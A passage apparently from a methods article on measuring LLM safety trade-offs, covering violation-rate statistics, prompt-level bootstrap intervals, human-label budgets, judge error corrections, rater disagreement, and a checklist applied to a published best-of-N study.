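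The same insensitivity is a serious weakness in a measure of safety, where a rare failure can matter most. Sriraman and Block's analysis is entirely theoretical and has no safety penalty, so it provides no method for choosing λ. They defend win rate as a general measure of quality, where people only compare responses and the numerical reward is somewhat artificial.

Win rate is a good way to report helpfulness because it uses only the order of the responses, so the reward model's arbitrary zero and units don't affect it. For safety, the violation rate is a better headline number because readers can interpret it without knowing the cost model's scale. Reports should also include a tail cost when there are enough responses to estimate one. With 1,000 responses, the worst 1% is only ten, which people can read instead.

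The team should choose the statistic before it sees the results, because with four to choose from, it can probably find one that favours the λ it already prefers.

### Intervals and the number of human labels

Responses to the same prompt aren't independent, so a confidence interval should treat the prompt as the sampling unit. Landesberg uses a bootstrap that redraws whole prompts. When two settings of λ are compared, each redrawn prompt keeps its responses from both settings, and the middle 95% of the resulting differences is the interval. If the test contains several rewordings of one question, they should be redrawn together.

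When a correction uses human labels, Fiedler also resamples the labels, because the error rates are estimates too. The interval still leaves out some sources of uncertainty, such as the choice of judge and the relevance of the prompts to real use.

A bootstrap fails when the test finds no violations, because every resample also has none. For example, Al Hasan and Biswas list several models at 0.00% ± 0.00 for unsafe answers on XSTest. Zero events in n trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 unsafe prompts.

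The number of human labels needed depends on how the team uses them. Suppose the team has 1,000 responses at one λ, 10% of which are true violations, and uses the judge from the earlier example. It can have people label 200 of them, chosen at random.

| Use of the 200 labels | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Report the share that people marked unsafe | ±4.2 points |
| Estimate the judge's error rates and apply the Rogan-Gladen formula | ±7.0 points |
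| Combine labels and judge with PPI++ | ±3.6 points |

With this judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive when the correction is more precise. For a true rate of 10%, the judge has to be right about 93% of the time on both safe and unsafe responses, and for a rate of 5%, about 96%, even if its verdicts are free and unlimited. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

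They also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. This example is a poor guide to how many labels are needed, because its corrected score is zero and the interval does not extend below zero. In their Chatbot Arena tests, the average interval widths were between 18 and 27 points.

A team needs about 860 human labels to estimate a 10% violation rate with an interval of ±2 points from human labels alone. The 300 labels on changed pairs gave an interval of ±1.4 points for the difference between two settings. So a team with too few labels to measure the absolute rate well can still find out whether a larger λ helped.

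### When the raters disagree

Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that raters agree or that the team has a rule for settling disputes, and they treat the resulting labels as the truth. Errors in those labels can bias the corrected violation rate. If the judge is perfect, the true violation rate is 10%, and raters mislabel one response in ten at random, the raters will call 18% of the responses unsafe. Half of those are actually safe, so the judge appears to catch only 50% of unsafe responses. The Rogan-Gladen correction then changes the judge's correct estimate of 10% to the raters' 18%.

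Using three raters per response reduces the problem. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time instead of 10%, and the measured violation rate is 12.2%. With a fixed budget, only a third as many responses can be labelled. The smaller sample is worth accepting when violations are rare, because even a few mistakes on safe responses can then outnumber the real violations.

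Two careful people may disagree about whether a joke is hateful or a chemistry answer is too detailed without either making an error. A majority vote hides that disagreement, so in these cases the share of raters who called the response unsafe is more informative. If a larger λ mainly removes responses on which raters split, the safety gain depends on whose standard the team adopts, and the team should state this in the report.

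The procedure for human checks needs the same scrutiny as the judge. In Al Hasan and Biswas's study of 21 models, one author examined 50 XSTest cases on which the two judges disagreed, and reported agreeing with one judge in 47 cases and with the other in 41. These counts should total no more than 50, because a person can match at most one of two different labels. The judges could label a response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Perhaps Al Hasan and Biswas selected the cases using all three labels but counted agreement only on safe versus unsafe. If so, at least 38 of the 50 disagreements were about whether a harmless response was a refusal, and the check provides little evidence about which judge recognises harm.

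### A checklist for published curves

The right-hand column applies the questions to Chittepu and colleagues' best-of-N results.

| Question | Chittepu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Which base model, reward model, cost model, N and budget does each λ belong to? | Reported, but not the β used in calibration |
| How many selected responses changed between settings? | Not reported |
| Did the evaluator help to select the responses, or share data with the models that did? | It didn't select them, but the Beaver models' data come from the same group as the selector's |
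| Did people label the changed responses? | No human labels reported |
| Does each score follow its own criterion when helpfulness and safety vary independently? | Unknown; they give only correlations across methods |
| If the curve counts violations, did someone estimate the judge's errors at each λ? | Doesn't apply, since the curves show average scores |
| Do harmless prompts show the cost in refusals? | No; the questions come from BeaverTails |
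| Could the chosen statistic hide rare, severe failures? | Yes, because it is an average |
| Is there an interval, resampled by prompt, for the difference between settings? | None reported |
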